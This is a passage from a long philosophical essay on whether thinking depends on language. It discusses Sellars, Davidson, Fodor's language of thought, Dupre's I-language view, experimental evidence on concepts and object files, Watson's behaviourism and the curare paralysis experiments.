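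Jones models these inner episodes on speech, as physicists model the molecules of a gas on familiar objects that move and collide. Like speech, the episodes have meaning, so Tom's is about the ice and is true or false. But physicists don't suppose that molecules resemble those objects in every respect, and Jones likewise explains that no hidden tongue is wagging inside Tom and that the episodes make no sound. They aren't words that Tom imagines hearing either, because Jones doesn't yet have the idea of a mental image.

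Jones teaches his theory to everyone else, and they begin to apply it to one another. When Tom sees Dick glance at the sky and pick up a coat, he says, "Dick is thinking that it will rain." Dick can apply the theory to himself using the same kind of evidence, his own behaviour. Jones then trains him to do without the evidence. He applauds when Dick says "I am thinking that it will rain" and his behaviour supports it, and frowns when he says it and his behaviour doesn't. Eventually Dick gives fairly reliable reports of his thoughts without observing his behaviour. As Sellars put it, the language of the theory has "gained a reporting role".

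Dick now has private thoughts, in that he can know what he is thinking in a way that Tom can't, and he can keep it from Tom. But Sellars denied that this is "absolute privacy", because Dick reports his thoughts using a concept for which behaviour counts as evidence, just as the behaviour of a gas counts as evidence about its molecules. Dick can also be wrong about his own thoughts, and he may not notice some of them.

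The training resembles that of Carnap's tired child, who learns from his mother to say that he is happy. But Carnap was then trying to translate statements about minds, whereas Jones introduces thoughts as unseen causes. Jones therefore needn't define any thought by the behaviour it leads to, and he can allow that this behaviour also depends on what the person wants. Sellars noted that these thoughts may turn out to be events in the brain, although Jones himself has no such idea.

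Sellars also offered a way to tell one thought from another, which Carnap's analysis of Mr A lacked. On his account, the thought that the coat is ugly differs from the thought that it is expensive in the same ways as the corresponding sentences differ, namely in what prompts them, what follows from them and what they lead people to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* credits him with the first explicit functionalist account of states like belief, meaning one that identifies them by their roles.

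The story alone doesn't support the dependence thesis. It makes the *concept* of a thought depend on public language, but Tom was thinking about the ice before Jones gave anyone a word for thinking, just as gases contained molecules before physicists described them. Sellars said only that his account is compatible with the idea that people acquire the ability to think as they learn to speak. Someone could accept the whole story and still hold that dogs think.

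Roderick Chisholm argued against Sellars, in letters the two published in 1958, that noises and marks mean something only because people use them to express thoughts, so the meaning of language has to be explained by thoughts and not the other way round. Sellars could agree that thoughts cause speech, since in Jones's theory Tom's thought leads to his remark, but he denied that we understand thoughts first. He held that we learn what it is for a thought to be about ice by learning what it is for a sentence to be about ice. His reply is about how we understand thoughts, and it doesn't answer Chisholm's other question, which was what gives the sentence its meaning.

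### Thinking out loud

In *Language as thought and as communication* (1969), Sellars rejected the view that people speak only to convey their thoughts, and so must have the thoughts before they speak. He agreed that telling somebody something is an action with a purpose, but thought that people also say things without trying to affect anyone. A man alone by a pond who exclaims "The ice is thin!" is thinking this out loud, rather than informing himself of something he already thinks.

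Sellars also used the paper to explain how a child could learn to think by learning to talk. If speaking a language meant obeying its rules, the child would have to understand the rules first, so she would already need to be able to think. Sellars responded by distinguishing rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. A clock ought to strike on the hour, and its owner has to see that it does. Similarly, a child ought to say "red" when she sees something red, and her parents, who understand this, encourage her when she does and correct her when she doesn't. At first she conforms to the rule without understanding it, but later she understands it and can teach it to her own children.

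In another paper, *Meaning as Functional Classification*, Sellars constructed a simplified theory in which thinking that the ice is thin is, in the primary sense, candidly saying so and, in a secondary sense, being about to say so. When a child learns to keep her thoughts to herself, it is as if she acquired a switch that stops her from saying what she is ready to say, and her silent thinking is the readiness that remains.

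On this theory, the woman who says "It suits you" isn't thinking aloud, because she isn't being candid. She is ready to say "It's ugly" but is holding it back. The theory is less convincing for the kinds of pondering that Price described, because someone who has puzzled over an argument for a minute may not have been about to say anything. That may be one reason to prefer Jones's theory, which allows inner episodes that are more than a readiness to speak.

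### Davidson's argument

Davidson went further than Sellars and argued that without language there are no thoughts at all. He did so in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and again in *Rational Animals* (1982). Put together, the two essays contain this argument:

1. A creature can have thoughts of any kind, including hopes, fears and doubts, only if it has beliefs.
2. It can have beliefs only if it has the concept of a belief.
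3. It has the concept of a belief only if it understands that a belief can be mistaken.
4. It can understand this only if it communicates with others in a language.
5. So only a creature with a language can have thoughts.

The first premise is fairly easy to accept, because nobody can hope that the ice will hold without believing something about ice. Davidson thought that nobody can have beliefs, desires or intentions without having all three, and that having any one belief requires having many others.

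He defended the second premise with an example about surprise. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, then empty the pocket and find none. If I am surprised, I must notice a contrast between what I believed before and what I believe now. To notice that contrast is to have a belief about my earlier belief, which requires the concept of belief.

The third premise is close to a definition, since someone who had no idea that beliefs can be false wouldn't know what a belief is. The fourth introduces language. Davidson began with an interpreter who hears an unfamiliar language and has to work out at the same time what its speakers mean and what they believe. If a man points at thick ice and says something that usually means "thin", the interpreter may conclude that he is mistaken or that she has misunderstood the word. The idea of a false belief helps her make sense of him. According to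 *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson's conclusion that thinkers must communicate comes from the constraints on such an interpreter.

Davidson also compared thinkers to surveyors. A person fixed to one spot can tell the direction of a distant tree but not how far away it is. To find the distance, she needs a second line of sight from another spot. Davidson suggested that a creature gets the idea of an objective world in a similar way, when it and another creature respond to the same thing and to each other's responses. He admitted that he didn't know how to prove that this is the only way to get the idea.

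Davidson didn't equate thinking with speech, so he didn't require a thinker to have a sentence for every thought. On his view, the woman can have a thought about the shoulders of the coat without having the words to express it, provided she speaks some language.

### Dogs, monkeys and infants

Davidson took his main example from Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and stands with its paws on the oak, barking into the branches. Most people would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

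Davidson asked what exactly a dog thinks if it believes that a cat is in an oak. The oak may also be the oldest tree in sight and the tree that the cat climbed last week. Does the dog then believe that the cat is in the oldest tree? Davidson also doubted that the dog could have a belief about a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water.

Wittgenstein had raised a similar question when he observed that a dog may fear its master will beat it, but we can't say it fears he will beat it tomorrow. *Donald Davidson*, a guide to the essay, suggests reading the whole essay as an explanation and defence of that remark.

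These doubts show that English sentences may describe a dog's beliefs poorly, but not that the dog has no beliefs. It may think of the oak as a tall thing that cats go up, and have other beliefs about cats, climbing and barking that support this one. A two-year-old who says that the ball is under the sofa also knows very little about sofas, but few people would conclude that she has no belief about where the ball is.

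A more direct objection to the second premise is that an animal can apparently correct an error without having the concept of one. If the dog catches the cat's scent at the maple, it will leave the oak and bark up the maple instead. It has to respond to the world differently, but it doesn't have to think, "I was wrong." In an experiment reported in 1928, the American psychologist O. L. Tinklepaugh let a monkey watch him hide a piece of banana under a cup, then secretly replaced the banana with lettuce. When the monkey lifted the cup, it didn't take the lettuce, which it would normally have eaten, but searched for something else.

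The monkey seems to have expected banana. Davidson could say that it was startled rather than surprised, because it didn't compare its earlier belief with a later one. But then the coin example shows only that this reflective kind of surprise requires the concept of belief, not that a creature must be capable of such surprise to believe anything.

Davidson's defenders have a better reply, which is that correcting an error isn't enough for having beliefs. A thermostat corrects itself when a room gets too cold, and nobody thinks it had a false belief about the temperature. They may then ask what else the monkey has. One answer is that the monkey's expectation was about a particular food in a particular place, and could combine with different desires to produce quite different behaviour. A monkey that had just eaten its fill of bananas, for example, might have left the cup alone. Chisholm and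 Geach thought beliefs work this way in people, and this account doesn't involve a concept of error.

Young children pose a problem for Davidson's argument. In a test that the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, children hear about a boy named Maxi, who puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. When the experimenter asks where Maxi will look for his chocolate, most three-year-olds choose the cupboard where it is now, while most five-year-olds choose the one where he left it. If three-year-olds fail because they don't yet understand that beliefs can be false, then Davidson's argument implies that they have no beliefs, even though they can already talk.

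Perhaps the test is too difficult for children, and they understand false belief before they can pass it. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that infants of 15 months looked longer when a woman reached for a toy in its true location than when she reached for it where she falsely believed it to be. Other researchers have had mixed success in repeating results of this kind. But if infants do understand false belief at that age, they do so when they can say only a few words, which makes the fourth premise harder to maintain. Davidson could answer that they have been communicating with their parents by looks and gestures for months, which is true, but he required communication in a language.

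Even Davidson's comparison with surveyors suggests that a creature might manage without a second person. A single surveyor can measure the distance to a tree by taking sightings from two places. Crusoe might see a stick that looks bent in the water, then run his hand along it and find it straight. He would then have a reason to distinguish how the stick looks from how it is. Davidson would ask what makes Crusoe treat this as a conflict about one stick rather than two unrelated experiences. That is a fair question, but a second person wouldn't obviously help Crusoe answer it, since he would also have to work out that she was responding to the same stick.

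The dependence thesis also has to allow for the time when a child is learning to talk. If she has no thoughts before she has a language, then at some stage she is neither a thinker nor merely a creature that responds to things. Davidson accepted this, and observed that we have good ways to describe mindless nature and thinkers, but not what comes in between.

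## Fodor's argument that thought has a language of its own

Against Davidson, Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that a child could not learn to talk unless she was already thinking. He held that she thinks in an inborn mental code, which philosophers often call Mentalese.

Preston treats the *Tractatus* as a forerunner of this proposal. Wittgenstein left it to psychologists to find out what thoughts are made of, and Fodor believed they had begun to do so. Their best theories of perception, decision-making and understanding speech described the mind as computing, and he argued that it must therefore have symbols to compute with.

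### Symbols and their roles

On Fodor's hypothesis, Tom believes that the ice is thin if he has a symbol in his head that means that the ice is thin and that plays the role of a belief. It plays that role if, for instance, it combines with his wish to stay dry to keep him off the pond. If he *wanted* the ice to be thin, so that he could fish through it, a symbol with the same meaning would play a different role, and might lead him to fetch salt to melt it. Philosophers describe these roles metaphorically by saying that the symbol is in Tom's "belief box" or his "desire box".

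Unlike Carnap, Fodor can distinguish the thought that a coat is ugly from the thought that it is expensive, because the two involve different symbols. He also avoids Chisholm and Geach's objection, because he doesn't try to translate each belief into behaviour.

On this hypothesis, thinking is a series of events in which such symbols occur and cause one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of someone who infers "Moby Dick is a mammal" from "Whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale", all in Mentalese. Complex symbols are built from simpler ones according to rules of syntax, and their meaning depends on the parts and how they are arranged.

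Fodor held that what happens to a symbol depends only on its syntax. Suppose a mechanism finds two sentences joined by the symbol for "and" and copies out the first. It will go from "The ice is thin and the pond is deep" to "The ice is thin" without registering what either sentence is about. If the longer sentence is true, so is the shorter one. Fodor thought this explained how a physical object, whose parts understand nothing, can reason correctly.

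The American philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in a 1977 review that a thinker can have a belief that none of its symbols expresses. A programmer had told him that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But no symbol in the program meant "I should get my queen out early". The program represented positions on the board, and it brought its queen out early as a by-product of how it processed them.

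Fodor replied that a system needs symbols for what it processes, but not for the rules it follows in doing so. He required a symbol only when a thought is a step in someone's thinking. Most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but they need no symbol for this until somebody raises the question. The restriction is reasonable, although it leaves out some of what people ordinarily call beliefs. A man who changes the subject whenever his brother mentions money may never have had the thought that money is a dangerous topic, yet his wife may be right to say that he believes it.

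### Thoughts made of parts

Fodor's argument from productivity starts from the fact that there seems to be no longest thought:

1. Anyone who can think that Tom's daughter is on the ice can think that Tom's daughter's daughter is on the ice, and so on without limit.
2. A finite brain can't keep a separate, unstructured state ready for each of these thoughts.
3. It could produce any of them if it had a finite stock of symbols and rules for combining them that apply again to their own results.
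4. So thoughts are probably combinations of this kind.

Everyone loses track after a few daughters, so a critic can reply that the unlimited ability isn't real and needs no explanation. But the argument doesn't need the ability to be unlimited. People often have thoughts they have never had before, such as that a heron is standing on the bonnet of the vicar's car, and they need no training to have them.

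The argument from systematicity starts from the fact that someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We should expect this if both thoughts consist of the same three symbols in different arrangements, but it would be a coincidence if each thought were a single unstructured state.

These arguments support the claim that thoughts have parts, but the parts need not form sentences. Maps also have parts that can be rearranged, so anyone who can draw a map with the pond north of the church can draw one with the church north of the pond. Fodor's defenders answer that much of what people think can't be expressed in maps or pictures. It is hard to see, for example, how a map could show that if the bridge is closed, either the ferry is running or nobody can cross. This is a good reason to think that some thinking is sentence-like, though Fodor allowed that people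 also use mental images.

In 1988 Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn used both arguments against connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units that excite or inhibit one another. They argued that such a network would have systematic thoughts only if it implemented a symbol system. Their argument is weaker now because language models, which are very large networks, handle rearranged sentences easily although nobody programmed them with a Mentalese. They may have developed something like symbols in training, but systematicity alone doesn't prove that they did.

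### How a child could learn her first word

Neither argument shows that the symbols aren't English words. For that, Fodor relied on an argument about learning. Suppose a child is learning the English word "ice":

1. To learn what "ice" means, she has to guess what it applies to and test her guess against what adults say.
2. The right guess is that "ice" applies to ice. To make this guess, she needs some way of representing ice that doesn't use the word "ice".
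3. If she represents it in a language that she learned earlier, she needed a still earlier way of representing things in order to learn that language.
4. This can't go back forever, so she must have a medium of thought that she never learned.
5. Every natural language is learned, so this medium isn't a natural language.

The first premise is the weakest. In Sellars's account, a child whose parents train her to say "red" at first conforms to a pattern without guessing about it. Fodor could reply that she must still pick out red things to conform, as Price had said about snow. But an ability to pick things out need not involve a symbol that could occur in a guess.

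The argument also has a consequence that many philosophers find incredible. If learning a word means matching it with a symbol one already has, a child must be born with a symbol for every word she will ever learn, or with simpler symbols from which she can build them. Fodor doubted that most words can be defined in simpler terms, so he concluded that even the concept *carburettor* is probably inborn.

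Even if all the steps are sound, they show only that a child's *first* medium of thought isn't English. She might begin in Mentalese and later do some or all of her thinking in English. Fodor needs other arguments to rule this out.

### The keys in the basket

The best known of these arguments is about ambiguity. Dupre (2020), in *What would it mean for natural language to be the language of thought?*, illustrates it with the sentence "She put the keys in the basket on the floor." Suppose a woman says this to her husband about their daughter. The words can group in two ways:

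- She put [the keys in the basket] [on the floor]. The keys were in the basket, and the daughter moved them to the floor.
- She put [the keys] [in the basket on the floor]. The basket was on the floor, and the daughter dropped the keys into it.

If the daughter took the keys out of a basket on a shelf and laid them on the floor, the sentence is true on the first reading and false on the second. If she took them from her pocket and dropped them into a basket by the door, it is false on the first and true on the second. Her father may not know which of these his wife means.

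His wife does know. She saw their daughter take the keys from the basket on the shelf, and her thought is unambiguous. It is true in the first situation and false in the second. But she would use the same words, aloud or silently to herself, if she meant the other thing. If her thought were only that string of words, nothing in it would make it the first thought rather than the second. So, by Leibniz's law, her thought isn't the string of words. Fodor's explanation is that Mentalese has a different sentence for each thought, and she has only one of them in mind.

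Someone who believes she thinks in English could reply that she was silently saying something longer, such as "She took the keys out of the basket and put them on the floor." But she may not have said anything like that to herself, and the longer sentence is also ambiguous, since "them" could refer to things other than the keys.

Another argument is that a sentence can be less specific than the thought it expresses. "He stole them from her" can be about any man, any things and any woman, but a person who thinks it knows whom she is accusing. Other sentences leave out words that the thought seems to include, as "She loved him, and he her" leaves out the second "loved."

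People can also have the same thought in different languages. An English speaker says "I'm hungry" and a Spanish speaker says "Tengo hambre", which literally means "I have hunger". If the two sentences express the same kind of thought, that thought can't be identical to both, because they contain different words in different arrangements. Fodor would say that each speaker translates from Mentalese.

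### Natural language as the medium

In a book of the late 1990s, the British philosopher Peter Carruthers argued from introspection that at least conscious thoughts take place in natural language. Many people find that they work out what to do next in English, and it would be odd if they were only translating thoughts that had taken place in some other form. Silby (2000), in *Revealing the Language of Thought*, argues from economy that people already have one language that can explain the structure of their thoughts, so there is no need to suppose that they have a second, hidden one.

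In 2002 Carruthers proposed that the mind contains specialised systems, or modules, which can't easily share their results, and that language combines those results. One module might track the shape of a room and another might track colours. The sentence "It's to the left of the blue wall" contains information from both, so a person who forms it, even silently, has a thought that neither module could have produced alone. Experiments that block inner speech provide evidence about this proposal.

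Fodor's argument about learning doesn't affect Carruthers, whose claim is only about people who already have a language. As for ambiguity, he can say that the words of the woman's silent sentence about the keys are already grouped in one way when it occurs to her. Dupre points out that the appeal to introspection applies only to conscious thoughts, and that introspection may be a poor guide to how the mind works. The words people notice could result from thinking in some other form.

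Dupre's own, more ambitious defence of natural language is that Fodor's arguments rely on an outdated picture of what a language is. In the everyday sense, a language is a public set of conventions that millions of people share and that children learn from adults. Many linguists who follow Noam Chomsky instead study a system in each person's mind that builds complex structures out of simpler ones. Chomsky called this system an I-language. People make its products public by speaking, writing and signing.

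On this conception, the words about the keys form two different sentences that English speakers happen to pronounce alike. The woman's I-language gives them different structures, which correspond to the bracketed versions above. She has only one of these structures in mind, so her thought can be identical with it. Similarly, "She loved him, and he her" contains a second, unpronounced "loved". Pronouns need a different treatment, because "he" is the same word each time but each use of it refers to a particular man. Dupre therefore identifies a thought with a particular use of a sentence, not with the sentence in general.

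Spanish and English are harder to deal with. Dupre can defend the identification of thought with language in its cleanest form only by adopting a controversial hypothesis. It holds that all human beings have the same I-language apart from vocabulary, and that languages otherwise differ only in how people pronounce the structures it builds. For example, English speakers put "what" at the front of "What did Harry buy?", while Mandarin speakers leave the corresponding word after the verb. On this hypothesis, speakers of both languages build a structure with the question word in both places, but English speakers pronounce the first copy and Mandarin speakers pronounce the second. Dupre acknowledges that most linguists still think the structures themselves differ between languages.

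If the I-language is inborn, then children don't learn it, and Fodor's argument about learning doesn't apply. But Fodor was mainly concerned with what words mean, so Dupre's answer works only if the meanings are inborn too, or if children acquire them by something other than guessing.

Dupre also mentions some evidence in favour of identifying thought with language. "Anton broke the bed" and "Anton made the bed" are both good English, and so is "The bed broke". But "The bed made" is ungrammatical and doesn't seem to express any complete thought, although making a bed requires an outside force just as breaking one does. If people thought in a separate code, we might expect them to understand "The bed made" as saying that something made the bed, just as they understand "The child seems sleeping" despite its bad grammar. This example is suggestive at most, because people can certainly think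 that someone made the bed, as they show by saying "The bed was made".

### Sentences that people understand but grammar forbids

Having answered the older arguments, Dupre raises a new one. To keep their theories simple, linguists have become more willing to say that a sentence is ungrammatical even though speakers accept it. Here "ungrammatical" means that the I-language can't build it. The problem is this:

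1. If thoughts are structures that the I-language builds, people can think only what it can build.
2. People understand some sentences that it can't build.
3. To understand a sentence is to grasp the thought it expresses.
4. So people can have thoughts that the I-language can't build, and must have some other medium for them.

One of his examples is "Ivan sneezed his tooth across the table." "Sneeze" doesn't take an object, which is why "Ivan sneezed Siobhan" makes no sense. Yet everyone understands what happened to the tooth. Dupre suggests that listeners may repair the sentence by turning it into a grammatical one, roughly "Ivan sneezed and thereby caused his tooth to move across the table." If so, the example supports the view that thought and language are the same thing, because the listener had to find a grammatical sentence to have the thought.

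But this kind of repair may explain too much, because it should work equally well for "Ivan sneezed violently his tooth across the table", which speakers reject. A defender could answer that the repair succeeds, because speakers understand the sentence, and that the sentence sounds bad for some other reason.

Dupre thinks another example is harder: "This is the department which employs a teacher who speaks every language." The obvious reading is that one teacher speaks them all. But Dupre and people he asked informally can also take it to mean that, for each language, the department has a teacher who speaks it. According to standard theory, the second reading requires a structure in which "every language" has moved out of the clause that begins with "who". A rule of grammar prevents this movement and also explains why nobody says "Which language did the department employ a teacher who speaks?"

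The second reading can be stated grammatically as "Every language is spoken by some teacher in this department," so the example doesn't reveal a thought that English can't state. Perhaps listeners convert the original sentence into this one. Dupre would then have to explain why they can rescue this sentence but not the question about which language in the same way. He concludes that the issue is open and admits that his example is marginal, since the second reading is a little unnatural.

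Dupre's version of natural language is inborn, private, unambiguous and much the same in everyone, which is how Fodor described Mentalese, so the two sides now have less to disagree about. The remaining question is whether the system that builds thoughts is also the one that builds the structure of sentences. Even if Dupre's hypothesis is true, the woman doesn't necessarily think in English in the ordinary sense.

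### Whether thought needs a medium

Fodor, Carruthers and Dupre assume that thinking takes place *in* something. Hans-Johann Glock, a philosopher influenced by the later Wittgenstein, rejects this assumption in an essay in Preston's collection. According to Preston, Glock holds that a thought is the thought it is because of how the thinker would explain it.

This gives a simple answer to the argument about the keys. If the husband asks his wife what she meant, she will say that their daughter took the keys out of the basket and left them on the floor. On Glock's view, that is what makes it true that she had the first thought, and nothing unambiguous needs to have been in her head at the time.

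Fodor can reply, as Geach did to Ryle, that something must explain why she would give this answer rather than the other. That is plausible, but the explanation could be her memory of what she saw, which need not be a sentence. To show that it is one, Fodor has to return to his arguments from productivity and systematicity. Glock's view also has a problem, since, as Preston observes, taken alone it implies that creatures without language can't think because they can't explain anything.

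Another objection in the spirit of Wittgenstein is that inner symbols need a meaning as much as spoken words do. If "ice" means ice because it corresponds to a Mentalese symbol, something must give that symbol its meaning. An interpreter inside Tom's head couldn't do so, because the interpreter would need thoughts too. Fodor answered that the symbol means ice because ice causes it to occur. But a sheet of glass on a dark evening may also cause it to occur, and then Tom should count as mistaken. The same problem arose with the diarist who had a fever. Fodor proposed that glass causes the symbol to occur only because ice does, while ice would cause it to occur even if glass did not. Critics doubt that this distinguishes mistakes from correct uses in every case.

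Dennett later objected, in the same collection, that Fodor treats an advanced human accomplishment as the foundation of all cognition. People do talk silently to themselves, and sometimes have thoughts they haven't framed in any natural language, but Dennett considers both sophisticated achievements. He regards public words as tools that let people organise information and extend what their brains can do, much as the cashier's "carry two" saves her from keeping the whole sum in view. He also thinks Fodor modelled the mind on one design of computer, with little regard for biology. If Dennett is right, learning a language changes how people think, but they were not already thinking in sentences.

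### Evidence from concepts, shapes and moving objects

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, defend the hypothesis with experimental evidence, much of it from outside the study of language. They list six features that make a system of representation more language-like. A language-like system has separate parts, as "pink square" has one word for the colour and another for the shape, whereas a picture of a pink square shows both with the same patch. Its parts keep their identity when they change roles, as "John" does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". It also applies predicates to subjects, has symbols for "not", "and" and "or", supports automatic inference, and can represent abstract categories, such as bottles in general. A system can have some of these features without the others, but the hypothesis predicts that they will tend to occur together.

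One of their examples is an experiment in which Steven Piantadosi and colleagues taught people invented words. A "wudsy" might be the tallest object that is either blue or green. The researchers then compared people's learning with that of various computer models. Models that only compared new objects with earlier examples matched people poorly. Models that built definitions out of a single logical symbol did better, those with a full set including "and", "or", "not" and "if" did better still, and those that also had symbols like "all" and "some" did best. This suggests that people combine logical symbols when they learn such concepts. But people who already speak a language could be combining words like "or" and "tallest", so the experiment doesn't distinguish Mentalese from English.

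A study of shapes does better in this respect. French adults, French kindergartners and Himba adults from southern Africa with no formal schooling had to spot the odd shape in a group. A model that describes each shape by a list of geometric properties matched their performance more closely than the neural networks tested. The Himba adults had no words for geometric shapes, so they can't have been silently reciting the names. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues don't claim that no network could match these results, and newer networks may do better than those of 2021.

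They rely most on object files, the records the visual system uses to keep track of an object as it moves and changes. People who see several objects may forget an object's colour but remember its tilt, or the reverse, and may remember a book's colour but not whether it was open. They also swap features, recalling one object's colour as another's. This is easier to explain if the record contains separate symbols for the object, its colour and its tilt than if it is like a photograph. People lose features independently even when experimenters keep them from naming what they see, and infants who can't yet talk may lose track of an object's features but not of the object.

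Object files are therefore good evidence for inner symbols that aren't words. They are weaker evidence that thinking uses such symbols, because they belong to perception, and remembering that something was red is very different from wondering whether to sell a house. A system could also store an object's properties separately, like entries in a table, without having symbols for "if" or "or". Quilty-Dunn and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody has looked for logical symbols in object files.

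Several commentaries accompanied their paper. *Language-of-thought hypothesis: Wrong, but sometimes useful?* (2023) suggests that their evidence is compatible with a more modest view, on which inner sentences are a convenient simplification of processes that don't fully meet the requirements. We might similarly predict a crowd's movements by treating it as a fluid. In another commentary, Hartshorne agrees that language-like representations are part of the best theory, but argues that they can't be understood apart from the rest of it. In their reply, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) call the hypothesis *a working hypothesis in cognitive science*, a milder description than "the best game in town". Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, define it as a thesis about the structure of mental representations. Their earlier paper with Quilty-Dunn had already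 allowed that the mind also uses images, maps and other formats.

### What Fodor leaves of the identity thesis

If Fodor is right, a version of the identity thesis is true. Thinking is the use of symbols, as Ayer said, but the symbols aren't the words and images he had in mind. Tom can notice the word "ice" going through his head, and can choose it or mispronounce it, but he can't do any of this with a symbol of Mentalese. "Use" also has a weaker sense here, because processes in Tom's brain operate on the symbol, rather than Tom himself.

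Fodor can easily explain how people think one thing and say another. The woman has a Mentalese sentence in her belief box that means that her friend's coat is ugly, but she utters an English sentence that means something else. He can also explain how she might have a thought about the shoulders that she can't put into words, because some Mentalese sentences may have no English translation. Preston notes that the same explanation can be given for words on the tip of the tongue. But it can be given for any feeling of having an unspoken thought, even when that feeling is mistaken.

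Rey (1998) says in *Language of thought* that the code could exist in people who claim not to think in words and in chimpanzees. If it does, the dependence thesis is false.

Fodor's version is also harder to refute than Ayer's. Someone who had a definite thought with no words or images in mind would be a counterexample to Ayer, but Fodor would expect such cases, because he never supposed that people could notice the symbols. Evidence against him would have to concern the structure of thought. For example, it would count against him if many people could think that John loves Mary but could not think that Mary loves John.

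## Whether thinking always takes place in inner words

Many people who say they think in language mean that thinking is talking to oneself in English or another natural language, which is a simpler claim than Fodor's. Psychologists have been testing this idea since the early twentieth century. The first version they refuted was the most physical one, that silent thinking consists of tiny movements of the speech muscles.

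### Watson's hidden movements

John B. Watson founded behaviourism, the school that confined psychology to what an observer can record. In 1919 he identified thought with "language mechanisms". Otis attacked this idea in *Do we think* (1920), noting that these mechanisms were muscles.

Watson soon qualified the claim. In *Is Thinking Merely the Action of Language Mechanisms?* (1920), he wrote that he had never really held it and had exaggerated to make things clear to beginners. He now argued that "A whole man thinks with his whole body". He thought the throat and tongue matter to thinking much as the right arm matters to a tennis player, who uses his whole body but would play like a novice if someone cut a few muscles in that arm. Deaf people who sign use their hands and faces instead, and anyone may use a shrug in place of a word. He concluded that thinking is "largely a verbal process".

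Watson also used "thinking" more broadly than Ayer later did, to cover everything people say under their breath, including nursery rhymes. If a boy silently recited the cashier's sum by rote, Watson would count this as thinking and Ayer would not.

Watson argued mainly from how children develop. Small children think aloud. Later they whisper, then only move their lips, and eventually most show no outward sign of speech. He saw no reason to think it becomes a different kind of process at the last step. Someone turning a large puzzle box over in his hands will make much the same movements on a smaller scale if given a copy a tenth of the size. Watson believed that thinking is speech reduced in the same way.

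To see what the hidden part of thinking is like, Watson asked people to think aloud. A colleague staying in the same apartment had noticed a curved nickel pan on an adjustable stand, and Watson asked him to work out what it was for. The colleague suggested an invalid's table, but decided that it wouldn't hold a tray of dishes. He wondered whether the landlord was an inventor, but the man's hands seemed too big. On the third morning, after learning that the landlord's wife was a hairdresser, he considered whether the pan was for washing or weighing a baby, but remembered that the couple had none. Then he noticed that its curved end would fit a person's neck, and realised that a customer's hair was meant to spread out over the pan. Watson compared the colleague's false starts to those of a rat in a maze.

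The colleague's words record the suggestions he considered, but not how he came to see that the curve would fit a neck. T. H. Pear, another contributor to the same symposium, had made a similar complaint. William James had compared thought to a bird's series of flights and perchings, and Pear said that behaviourists describe only some of the perchings. Watson replied that nobody is entitled to assume that something different happens in the unobservable parts of a process.

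That is true, but nobody is entitled to assume that the same thing happens either. Watson imagined giving a friend a cigarette case with a secret catch and leaving him alone in a room with it. If the friend comes out half an hour later with the case open and undamaged, we can safely infer that he kept trying it with his fingers, because he had no other way to open it. But someone who solves a problem while sitting still has a brain as well as a tongue, and Watson's argument doesn't rule out that he used his brain instead.

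Watson had one piece of more direct evidence, from unpublished experiments by his colleague Karl Lashley. Lashley recorded people's tongue movements while they whispered a sentence and again while they only thought it. The two tracings had the same shape, though the second was smaller. But if people did other work in between, the tracings no longer matched. Watson answered that people can say the same word with many different combinations of muscles, just as they can write it while holding the pen in different ways. This reply creates a problem for him, because if quite different movements can belong to the same thought, something other than the movements must make it the same thought.

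### A man who could not move

Watson suggested tying down a deaf signer's hands and arms, perhaps restraining the head and eyes too, and then setting the signer an arithmetic problem. In 1947 the American anaesthetist Scott Smith went further and let three colleagues paralyse him with d-tubocurarine, a purified form of the arrow poison curare that stops nerves from moving the voluntary muscles. Surgeons had begun to use the drug in operations, and some doctors suspected that it also dulled the mind. If it did not, a patient might lie motionless and fully awake during surgery.

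Smith received two and a half times the dose needed to stop his breathing, and his colleagues ventilated him. He answered their questions by signalling with the muscles he could still move, until he could move none. When he recovered, he said his mind had been clear throughout and described what the others had done and said while he was paralysed.

If thinking consisted of movements of the tongue, hands or face, Smith should have stopped thinking while he could not move. A follower of Watson might reply that Smith only heard what happened at the time and thought about it afterwards. Smith reported that he did think at the time, but he could only report this once he could move again.

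A later experiment helps answer this objection. The blog post *How Thinking is Not Like Dancing* (2010) quotes Topulos, Lansing and Banzett, who describe volunteers answering questions promptly during paralysis. When the experimenter misunderstood an answer, the volunteers noticed and corrected him. They also worked through a branching questionnaire to tell him what they needed. They must have been thinking at the time, because each answer depended on the question before it.

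To answer, though, a volunteer needs some muscle that still works, so researchers usually put a tourniquet round one arm to keep the drug out of the hand. Watson held that people who lose one part of the body think with those that remain, so he could have said that these volunteers were thinking with their fingers. But it is hard to believe that people who had never signed could suddenly do all their understanding and correcting that way, and Smith, at the height of his paralysis, couldn't move his hands either. Given both experiments, Watson could attribute thinking to little besides the heart, the gut and the glands, which don't form words.

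Neither experiment counts against inner speech as most people understand it. Curare acts where nerves meet muscles, so Smith's brain could have prepared the words "They're taking my pulse" as usual, and even sent commands to his tongue, without his tongue moving. He may have talked to himself the whole time. The experiments refute the claim that thinking is muscular movement, but not Ayer's claim that it is the use of words and images.

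### The dispute over imageless thought

In the first decade of the twentieth century, German psychologists in Oswald Külpe's laboratory at Würzburg had already tried to find out whether people can think without words or images. In one early experiment, Karl Marbe asked people to lift two weights, say which was heavier, and describe what had gone through their minds. They mentioned sensations and sometimes images, but the answer had come to them without anything they could identify as the act of judging.

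This result suits Ayer, who also looked for a separate mental act of judging and couldn't find one. Karl Bühler's 1907 experiments are harder to reconcile with his view. Bühler read out a difficult saying, such as that thinking is so hard that many people prefer to judge. The listener said "yes" as soon as he understood it, then described how he had come to understand it. Listeners often reported suddenly knowing what the saying meant, or recalling a related idea, with no words or pictures that could account for it. Bühler concluded that thoughts are a distinct ingredient of consciousness, alongside sensations and images.

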